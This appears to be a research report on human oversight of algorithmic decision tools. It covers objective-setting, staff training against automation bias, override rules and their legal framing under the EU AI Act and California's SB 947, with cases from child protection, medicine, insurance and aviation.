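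It also helps to generate several good but different plans with the optimiser. To do this, an analyst finds the best score, allows a small drop from it, and searches for the most different plans within that limit. With the plain square-root objective, the best plan is 66 urban and 17 rural visits, but every full schedule between 50 urban with 25 rural and 80 urban with 10 rural scores within 1.5% of it. People in the villages would notice the difference between 10 visits and 25, even though it barely changes the score. If the driving times are rough estimates, a 1.5% gap may mean nothing. The manager can choose among these plans based on things the formula leaves out, such as which one the carers find least tiring.

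Before adopting a new version, the service should run it on past weeks and look at every decision that changes. For example, the optimiser could meet the requirement of 20 rural visits by always sending carers to the nearest village, because those trips are shorter. If the manager sees this in last year's data, she can add a minimum for each village before anyone misses a visit. She should set some weeks aside for a final test, because a version adjusted to fit a few familiar weeks may do badly in others.

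Past cases are less informative for a predictive model if the old policy affected the outcomes or nobody recorded the new target. Allegheny County has records of which children it removed, but it may have no reliable record of which children were in danger on the night of the call. The county would first have to decide what counts as danger and begin recording it. Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies choose targets together with workers, affected families and data scientists, while allowing for some of them having much more power than others.

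Finally, someone with the authority to set the goal should approve the change and sign a short record of it. The record should give the purpose, the versions the group rejected, the people expected to lose out and a date for review. The review date gives people a reason to return to the decision. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier warning that people often make such decisions early and quickly, and rarely look at them again.

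### Changing the goal to get a preferred result

A person who can change the goal may keep changing it until the model recommends what they already wanted. In its 2011 guidance, the OCC warned that people are less likely to challenge a model when its results favour them, and that their criticism concentrates on the parts that affect their own pay or measured performance. It advised banks to consider the motives behind such criticism and to seek views from outside the business that uses the model.

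Keeping the original goal does not avoid this danger. Somebody chose that goal too, perhaps because the data were cheap to collect or because it suited their department. A change of goal is also not suspect just because an unwelcome plan prompted it.

An objective isn't justified just because it produces the preferred plan, since such an objective is too easy to find. In the home-care problem, any plan that uses all 100 hours and includes both kinds of visit is the best plan for some weight *w* in the logarithmic formula. For *u* urban visits and *r* rural ones, that weight is 2*r*/*u*. The best plan is 98 urban visits and 1 rural one when the weight is about 0.02, and 2 urban visits and 49 rural ones when it is 49. Anyone reviewing the change should ask how many versions of the objective the manager tried, and see the ones she rejected.

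She should also state the new goal as a general rule and accept its results in other cases. Suppose a board member wants more visits to the village where his parents live. His colleagues would have good reason to be suspicious if he proposed a minimum number of visits for that village alone. A general rule would set the same minimum for every village, and he would have to accept it even in weeks when it takes carers away from his parents.

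The same check applies to the manager's own weight of 2/3. When the bridge closes, that weight leads to a plan of 60 urban visits and 10 rural ones. If she rejects that plan and insists on 20 rural visits, she would have to raise the weight to 4 to justify them. She may have a constraint in mind, such as a contract that guarantees those visits, and if so she can show her colleagues the contract. If she can't give a reason for the change, they should suspect that she chose the plan first and then picked a goal to fit it.

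## How can staff be trained to make the decision?

Staff can't tell whether they object to a prediction or to a goal unless they know what the model predicts, and many have never learned this. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) reports that call screeners in Allegheny County had little or no opportunity to learn about their tool or how to work with it. In *Sibyl* (2021), child-protection teams tried a similar score in a simulated case review, and one team said afterwards that it had not known "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it".

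### What staff need to learn

Training should start with what the model predicts and which data it uses. In Allegheny County, the tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A screener who knows this will realise that the score does not reflect how frightened a caller sounded.

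Staff also need to know where the model tends to fail, such as with parents in custody disputes who keep reporting each other. They need practice noticing when they have facts that the model lacks, and they need to know how to raise a doubt about the goal.

The screeners in *Sibyl* did not need to be taught the possible consequences of their decisions, because they already understood them from their professional training. They did not intend to leave the judgement of those consequences to an algorithm.

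Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues recommend that course designers first decide what a worker should be able to do, such as identify cases where the model is less reliable, then choose a way to test this, and only then write the lessons. The researchers sketched two exercises for screeners. In one, a worker decides past cases with the help of the score and gets immediate feedback. In the other, she guesses the score for each case and sees how close she was.

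The guessing exercise could have helped the Douglas County caseworkers who wrongly thought their tool counted criminal records. But a worker could learn to guess every score and still not know which scores to trust.

### Practising on cases where nothing is at stake

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested whether practice helps. Novices in a randomised online experiment screened reports of child maltreatment using AI predictions. They worked through cases much faster than they would on the job, without risk to a family. The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had used the case narratives, which the AI did not have, to learn when to rely on it.

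Most research on reliance compares each decision with a known right answer. This works only if the AI predicts the same thing the person wants to find out, which isn't the case in child protection. Researchers therefore proposed a standard called critical use, the ability to weigh an AI prediction against knowledge that only the person has. It measures how someone uses a prediction, regardless of what happens later.

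Suppose a trainee handles a report about a 15-year-old who has been missing school, and the tool scores it 18 out of 20. She reads in the narrative that he has moved in with his grandmother and is safe there, so she closes the case. Fourteen months later the grandmother dies, and a judge places him in care. The trainee's decision was a mistake when measured against the tool's target, but it met the standard of critical use because she considered a relevant fact that the tool lacked. A trainee who closed the case because she dislikes computers would fail that standard even if the boy never went into care.

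The same difficulty affects the feedback trainees receive in a course. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues warned in 2022 that measuring workers against the tool's target assumes they should learn to act like the tool. If trainers mark every decision by whether a judge later removed the child, trainees will learn to ignore the immediate danger they are supposed to assess.

The experiment does not show that the novices' decisions improved. Deciding more like experienced workers has some value, since Allegheny's workers caught many faulty scores in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. But experienced staff also make mistakes, like the probation officers who counted the same facts twice, and novices who learn to disagree as they do may also learn their mistakes.

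An agency could test whether the course improves screeners' decisions by having independent reviewers use everything learned later to judge whether each child was in danger on the night of the call. The reviewers should not know which screeners had taken the course.

### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

Advice on using AI is often general. Scientific American (2026), for example, quotes advice not to trust AI outputs without questioning them. Such a warning can make staff reject good and bad recommendations alike. Psychologists in Berlin tested whether people learn more from seeing an automated system fail.

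In an experiment that Dietrich Manzey's group published in 2008, people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but they still risked following a wrong one.

A follow-up suggests that a course that includes only one kind of failure may leave staff unprepared for others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, and the rest learned only that failures might occur. The first group watched the plant more closely and overlooked fewer faults that the aid did not announce. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and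 they followed wrong ones about as often as the others did. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement on either measure.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether they had seen it fail before. Failures affected people's later behaviour more than periods of reliable service did. Showing staff failures may therefore help trainers make a point quickly, but a few dramatic errors could also put staff off a good model.

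Teaching people to check more will not stop every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish several ways people end up following wrong advice. Some do not check all the relevant information. Others look at the evidence against the advice but discount it or fail to take it in. People who discount the evidence need practice in deciding what would change their minds.

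A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the Berlin experiments, in which training made people more careful but some still followed wrong advice, so a course can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy.

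### Learning where a model is right and wrong

Staff need to know which kinds of cases a model gets wrong, because a model that is right 90% of the time may be wrong about most cases of one kind. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at MIT designed a course to teach people to recognize these kinds of cases. Trainees work through selected examples, see where the model is right and wrong, compare similar cases, and write down a rule in their own words. For example, a radiologist might learn that the model is reliable on most chest X-rays but not on those of patients with a pacemaker.

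MIT News reported a test in which people answered questions about passages of text and could leave a question to the AI. Almost half of those who took a training course wrote accurate rules about the AI's abilities. They answered 63% correctly, compared with 54% for trainees whose rules were inaccurate. People who had no training but could see the AI's answers got 57%.

People who write accurate rules may simply be better readers, so the 9-point gap does not measure the effect of the course. If half the trainees scored 63% and half 54%, their average was between 58% and 59%, hardly better than the untrained group's. The trainees did have the harder task, though, because they could not see the AI's answers. The result suggests that people can learn to anticipate an AI, but that many will draw the wrong lesson from examples.

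He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, ran a larger test at a teaching hospital in China. In their first experiment, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans learned to diagnose lung cancer. They attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In half of the workshops, the trainees saw an AI system's analysis, which outlined the suspicious spot, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. Each trainee then classified 30 new scans, with or without the AI:

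| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's analysis in the workshop did better even when they had to work alone. The analysis may have helped them to learn which features of a scan matter. For those who had the AI in the test, the workshop also affected how they used its advice. The AI was right about 25 of the 30 scans, so the average results break down as follows:

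| Trainees who had the AI in the test | No AI in the workshop | AI in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 25 | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Correct diagnoses, out of 30 | 22.6 | 24.4 |

The improvement came entirely from following good advice more often. Trainees who had learned with the AI were no better at catching its mistakes, and even they were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 83.3% of the time.

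He and colleagues argue that the workshop also helped trainees to reject bad advice. They base this on a second analysis, in which they count the AI as recommending a cancer diagnosis only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. By that definition, 13 of its 30 recommendations were wrong, and trainees from the AI workshop rejected 81% of these, compared with 71% for the other trainees. But the trainees could see the probabilities, so one who saw an 80% chance of cancer and diagnosed cancer would count as having rejected the AI's advice, although she had agreed with it. The analysis in the table is therefore the better guide to whether people can catch mistakes.

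In the experiment, He and colleagues also found a drawback for hospitals that rely on second opinions. They calculated how often a majority of three trainees would be right. For trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, it was 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors had been unrelated. Trainees without any AI also shared many errors, but the gap for them was a little smaller. People who learn from the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a colleague who took the same course may be less useful than it seems.

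### Changing the display instead of training people

Better information on the screen can improve decisions without any teaching. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

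Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which physicians had seen these cues scored their diagnostic reasoning. The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

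The trial did not train anyone. The two groups differed only in the information they saw, so the trial can't show whether the physicians learned anything they could use without the cues. It also tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The rating for each case may account for most of the benefit in this trial, because an advertised accuracy figure seemed to make physicians doubt themselves in the heart-sound trial.

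The cues may also work less well in practice. Other language models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has planted, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. A wrong recommendation would then get a green light. A hospital that uses such ratings still needs physicians who can recognise a bad recommendation without them.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

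A physician who relies on AI for years may lose that ability. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls this de-skilling, the decline of a skill through long disuse. Each decision to let the AI do the work may be sensible, but together they leave the person without practice.

The best-known evidence concerns endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that these doctors detected at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. HRD's *Skill decay* incorrectly gives it as 6%. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign the AI at random, so the patients examined without it in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one.

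The Chinese trainees seem to show the opposite, since working with AI improved their unaided diagnoses. In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave some novices AI help with the first 15 scans but not the last 15. On the last 15, these novices did better than others who had worked alone throughout. But novices have little skill to lose, and the experiment covered a few hours of learning, not months of routine work.

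How well people learn also depends on the kind of help the AI gives. In research by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described by He and colleagues, students practised mathematics with a version of GPT that gave complete solutions, and they did worse once they lost access to it. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such declines were concentrated among people who had asked the AI for direct answers. The Chinese trainees, by contrast, had to make each diagnosis themselves, and the AI pointed out the features they needed to look at.

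The obvious remedy for de-skilling is to have staff practise the work that the AI took over. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a firm's choices to show that keeping a worker involved when she is less accurate than the AI lowers the quality of output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. Practising on old cases avoids much of this loss of quality. For example, an endoscopist could review recorded examinations without the AI's markings, where a missed finding would not harm a patient.

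*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the concern to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who only approves an agent's work gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, the idea that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

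Proposals for training include regular work without AI, lessons on which errors to expect and how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one, and practice in noticing when one's attention is flagging. Other proposals are to move people between tasks and to plant known errors in an agent's output. A worker who misses these errors may need a break or more training.

One missed error means little, because a worker who normally catches 80% of planted errors still misses 20% of them. She will miss three in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews. Staff might also learn to spot the planted errors and stop looking for others, an example of Goodhart's law.

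This is a position paper, so it argues for these measures but does not test them. Some of its evidence is software developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine gives them, but have to authorise an agent's actions partway through a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

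### Teaching people to question the goal

Direct evidence on how to train people to reframe a problem is scarce. The experiments on automated aids and cancer scans tested whether people accepted or rejected advice when the goal was fixed. None gave trainees a model that accurately predicted the wrong thing and then measured whether they noticed and reported it. The child-maltreatment experiment comes closest because the AI's target differed from the screener's aim, but the novices' task was to decide cases rather than challenge the target.

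Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) developed *The Situate AI Guidebook*, a toolkit to help public agencies and other interested groups discuss a proposed AI system early on, including how to formulate the problem. They argue that many failures of public-sector AI can be traced to decisions made at that stage. The toolkit structures the discussion, but it is not evidence that a course would make anyone better at spotting a misframed problem.

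Designing a training course can reveal problems with the tool. When Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues began to plan training with child-protection workers in 2022, they expected the work to show a need for fundamentally different tools as well as training on the existing one. If trainers cannot explain what a screener should do with a high two-year score for a child who is safe tonight, the agency should reconsider the tool or its instructions before it blames the screeners.

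### A sample training session

The session below combines these findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for nurses who use a list of patients ranked by their risk of a hospital stay in the next year. Each nurse works through 20 past or invented cases. The recommendation is sound in 14, and the other six contain two examples of each fault.

| Type of case | What the nurse sees | Good response | Feedback |
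|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (14 cases) | A high-ranked man says he feels fine | Follow the ranking | How many past patients with his score who also felt fine went into hospital |
| Wrong input (2 cases) | A low-ranked woman's letter mentions a hospital stay that is missing from her record | Correct the record and run the model again | Her new rank |
| Broken-leg fact (2 cases) | A flood has destroyed a low-ranked man's insulin, and he can't replace it this week | Override the ranking and call him now | Why this fact is plain, nearly conclusive and unknown to the model |
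| Misframed goal (2 cases) | A high-ranked man will need hospital care whatever a nurse does, while a lower-ranked woman would benefit from a visit | Decide today's case, then report the objection to the goal | How the list would change if it ranked patients by likely benefit |

The nurse writes down her decision and her reason before she gets feedback. The reason matters because she could decide to call the man with no insulin only out of distrust for the list. For the misframed cases, she also writes whether she would still object if every forecast were correct. The trainer should check that she has named what the programme's goal leaves out and knows whom to tell, and should not mark her down for disagreeing with the goal.

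Of the 20 training cases, 14 have sound recommendations, because trainees who see mainly errors may learn to reject everything. The other 30% contain a fault, which may be far more than in daily work, so the trainer should tell the nurses how often the real list is wrong. The trainer should also report results separately for each type of case, because a nurse who followed every recommendation would score 14 out of 20 despite missing every fault.

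A few months later, the nurses should work through new cases, some of them without the ranking, to show whether they remember the lessons and can still judge a patient unaided. If the hospital can't train everyone at once, it could choose at random who goes first and give the same cases to the nurses who are still waiting. Any difference between the two groups would then be fair evidence of what the nurses learned from the session, including whether it helped anyone recognise a misframed goal.

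## What rules, incentives and authority does the decision need?

A nurse who has learned to recognise a bad recommendation also needs the authority to reject it, and managers who will not penalise her for doing so. In the dispute over naviHealth, which belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth, the employer allegedly put pressure on staff to follow recommendations without forbidding overrides.

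### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

naviHealth manages the care of older patients who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its program, nH Predict, projects how many days of care each patient will need. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that, according to internal documents, managers had set clinical employees a goal. They were to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

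If the projection is 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A case manager who had to meet that goal for every patient would have almost no discretion. If the goal applied to her average, she could add a total of 17 days across 100 such patients. A single patient who needed three more weeks would put her over that limit, even if she had every right to override the projection.

A goal like this would also make patient records unreliable evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. If staff end care close to the projected day, the projections will look accurate in the records even when patients go home too soon. A model retrained on those records will make the same projections again.

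The company disputes the accusation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which depend on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. This account and STAT's report could both be true, because managers can measure staff against a figure that has no formal role in the decision.

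The families of two deceased members sued in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions and that UnitedHealth wrongly denied care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Judge John Tunheim let two claims go ahead, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that both claims rest on how the insurer had described its decision-making to members.

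On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested. These include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's page on the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to 14 September. In August the plaintiffs were still objecting to a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). At that point the motions to certify a class were still to come, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

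### How much freedom to give

An organisation can limit overrides openly instead. Suppose a worker would like to override 20 recommendations, and would be right about 8 of them and wrong about 12. These invented figures show what different rules might do:

| Rule | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may override freely | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| She must write down a reason, and drops the cases where she has little to write | 6 | 4 | +2 |
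| A second person must approve | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| She may change decisions only in the person's favour | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| She may make five overrides, and picks her strongest cases | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Each rule helps only if it stops more wrong overrides than right ones. If the paperwork stopped half of her right overrides and half of her wrong ones, she would make 4 right overrides and 6 wrong ones, and the organisation would still do better to forbid all overrides.

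Freedom to override an algorithm suits people who have useful private information and share the organisation's aims. Most of the bail judges had that freedom but did not meet both conditions.

Requiring written reasons for overrides makes people think and produces the kind of record that bank regulators once asked for. But it also makes following the recommendation easier than overriding it, because staff don't have to explain agreement. Supervisors in Allegheny County found the forms tedious and doubted that anyone read them. An organisation could remove the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the model.

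A second approver can catch a weak reason for an override, but the evidence on requiring approval is discouraging. Federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval to override risk levels, and their overrides still made the levels less accurate. Allegheny hotline workers were slightly inclined to follow mistaken scores when they needed approval to depart from them.

The European Union's two-person check on biometric matches applies to the machine's output, not to a worker's objection. Suppose each person would catch 70% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, about 10% of true matches will fail the check. If both make the same mistakes, perhaps because two faces look alike, 30% of false matches will get through, as they would with one checker. Checking separately, as the European Commission's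 text requires, should help prevent the two people from making the same mistakes.

It makes sense to allow overrides more freely in one direction when one error is much worse than the other. An insurer could let a case manager extend care beyond the projection on her own authority, but require a doctor's agreement to end it early. Such a rule shifts the average outcome. When England's exam regulator gave every pupil the higher of two grades, average grades rose. The rule is also hard to apply when places are scarce, because a decision in one person's favour then means refusing someone else.

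An organisation could also give more freedom to people whose earlier overrides turned out well. Differences in skill among the bail judges lasted long enough to make this plausible. But a short record may reflect luck, and beginners have no record and can't build one if they aren't allowed to override. They could start by writing down the overrides they would have made, so that someone can later compare these with the results.

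### Rationing overrides

A fixed allowance of overrides raises a question that the other rules do not, which is whether to use one now or save it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat this as a mathematical problem. Their example is a caseworker who places homeless households. The standing rule gives a scarce place to whoever is worst off, but another household may benefit more from it. The caseworker has a limited number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods, and does best by this rule:

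override if the gain now ≥ expected future gain if she keeps the override − expected future gain if she spends it

Suppose she has one override left. In any week there is a one-half chance that the standing rule is already right, a one-quarter chance that an override would give a family 4 more months of stable housing, and a one-quarter chance that it would give 10. Saving the override for the final week gains 3.5 months on average (¼ × 4 + ¼ × 10), so with two weeks to go, she should use it even if the gain is only 4 months.

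With three weeks to go, she should not use the override for a gain of 4 months, because saving it for the last two weeks has an expected gain of 5.25 months (½ × 3.5 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 10). She should wait for a gain of 10 months. Whether the same family gets the place therefore depends on the week.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that making every gain ten times as large would not change how often she should override, because saving an override would also be worth ten times as much. How often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed. When a few cases offer enormous gains, as when a placement prevents an imminent danger, she should save her overrides for them. When the gains are all fairly similar, she should use her overrides early, because a much better case is unlikely to turn up.

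The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there overrode the usual assignments in favour of a type of housing more often when people had recently moved out of it. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The first pattern fits the model, because overrides are easier to accommodate when places are free. The researchers acknowledge that the second could come from staffing or intake schedules. They also had to reconstruct the usual rule from data using decision trees, so some apparent overrides may have followed a rule that the trees missed.

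Before the agency decides how many overrides to allow, it has to settle whether it wants to do the most good with each place or help the worst off even when others would gain more. In the model, when two households compete for a place, half of the time the worse-off one benefits less than the other. With ten households, the standing rule picks the one that would benefit most only one time in ten. If the agency wants to do the most good, the problem is misframed, and an allowance of overrides only limits the number of corrections. If it wants to help the worst off, most of these overrides defeat its purpose.

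### Designing recommendations around the people who receive them

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the recommendations instead of restricting the people who use them. Developers usually build a system as if people would follow every recommendation, but people don't, and the results are often disappointing. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) of 53 articles that measured how well people alone, algorithms alone and the two together performed. The combination did best in only 16 of those articles.

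They split the result of an assisted decision into two parts:

result = result if people followed every recommendation + gain or loss from their departures

Suppose a manager assesses 100 applicants. She knows 50 of them well and is right about 45. She has to guess about the other 50 and is right about 25, for a total of 70. An algorithm is right about 40 in each group, for a total of 80. If she follows it only when she would otherwise be guessing, she will be right about 45 + 40 = 85, so overriding it adds 5 correct assessments compared with always following it. If she instead follows a random half of its recommendations in each group, she will average 75, so overriding it leaves her with 5 fewer, even though the algorithm is just as accurate.

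A developer who knows this pattern can withhold recommendations about applicants the decision-maker knows well. The developer can also train the system to be most accurate on the decisions she tends to get wrong, even if this makes it less accurate on others. McLaughlin and Spiess call this "learning from mistakes". It requires records of how people decided without help and how those decisions turned out, and an assumption about when people will take advice.

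In an online experiment, each participant made 25 hiring decisions with recommendations from a randomly chosen algorithm. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people take advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than both unassisted participants and the best algorithm working alone.

The applicants were hypothetical, and an experienced manager may respond differently from someone doing an online task. A design that fits people's habits may also stop working when those habits change. Developers might also take the idea too far. If staff discount every warning by half, a developer might exaggerate the warnings, and staff who found out would have good reason to discount them further. Withholding advice is easier to defend, because the developer can tell staff about it openly.

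The method also takes the designer's goal as given. A company could use it to get better hiring decisions, but it would work just as well for a company that had chosen the wrong measure of a good employee.

### When nobody should override

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems exchange data and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each crew has only seconds to respond and no time to consult the other.

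On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system on board, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

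The Tupolev's crew had a reason to override TCAS because a controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart, had given them a conflicting instruction. But the controller did not know which TCAS advisories either crew had received. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than those from TCAS.

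An override here can fail even when the reason for it is good, because the result depends on what the other crew does. Suppose each crew independently goes against its instruction one time in ten. The two aircraft will move in the same direction whenever exactly one crew does so, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If both crews always obey, this never happens. A crew's extra information would have to be extremely valuable to make up for that difference.

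After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made the rule explicit. Pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to its instruction. Engineers also improved the software to better recognise when both aircraft were moving the same way and reverse one of the instructions. People still used their judgement about the system, but they did so on the ground, and their decisions applied to every later flight.

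Few decisions in hospitals, courts or banks resemble this one. A bail judge's decision does not become dangerous because another judge decides differently, and a nurse usually has time to call a colleague. Forbidding overrides is reasonable when people must act together within seconds and the system has proved reliable. Otherwise, a ban would prevent people from acting on a decisive fact that the system doesn't take into account, known as a "broken leg".

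### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the fullest legal account of human oversight. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, place duties on the companies that develop a system (providers) and the organisations that use it (deployers).

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, as well as to disregard or reverse that output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities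 and suspend use.

A European insurer that punished its staff for departing from an algorithm's recommendations would find it hard to argue that those staff had the necessary authority. But neither article mentions performance targets, so a court or regulator would have to infer that the staff lacked it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

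The same amendment weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers systems of every risk level and is already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient knowledge. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Parliament and the Council justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies. The amendment kept Article 26's requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems.

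California has chosen a narrower law. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to its notification rules for "even the most innocuous tools". He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had described it as the first law of its kind in the United States in his press release *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

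The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and describe the employee's own data on request.

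This is a one-way check, since a reviewer can block the use of an output that counts against an employee but has no duty to look for misconduct the system missed. It could still be weak, because the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, and the law sets no standard for her training or the time she must spend. The law protects employees who assert their rights or help enforce it, but does not expressly protect a reviewer whose manager thinks she rejects too many outputs.

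The penalty is $500 for each violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a provision allowing workers to sue for damages. Enforcement is now up to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. In cases about the human check, once they show that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

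### Can an oversight rule protect a bad tool?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies and argues that most of them depend on people spotting and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence shows they do badly. The promise of a human check then makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the worker who approved the output.

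Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and agencies would need democratic approval before going ahead.

People do sometimes catch errors, as the Allegheny hotline workers did when a fault corrupted the scores they used. This supports keeping people involved, but an agency cannot count on the same result where staff have no records to check.

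Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a person can also explain a decision, treat the people affected with dignity or take responsibility. A man who is losing his job may want to put his case to someone even if she is unlikely to change the result. But Green's worry applies here too, since a sympathetic conversation with a person who has no power could make an unfair system look fairer.

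Defenders of the AI Act can add that it also requires providers to manage risks, check their data and test for accuracy, so it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 27, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify who is likely to be affected and how, and describe how people will oversee the system. This goes some way towards Green's proposal, but they do not have to show that the oversight works, and Article 27 does not require public approval.

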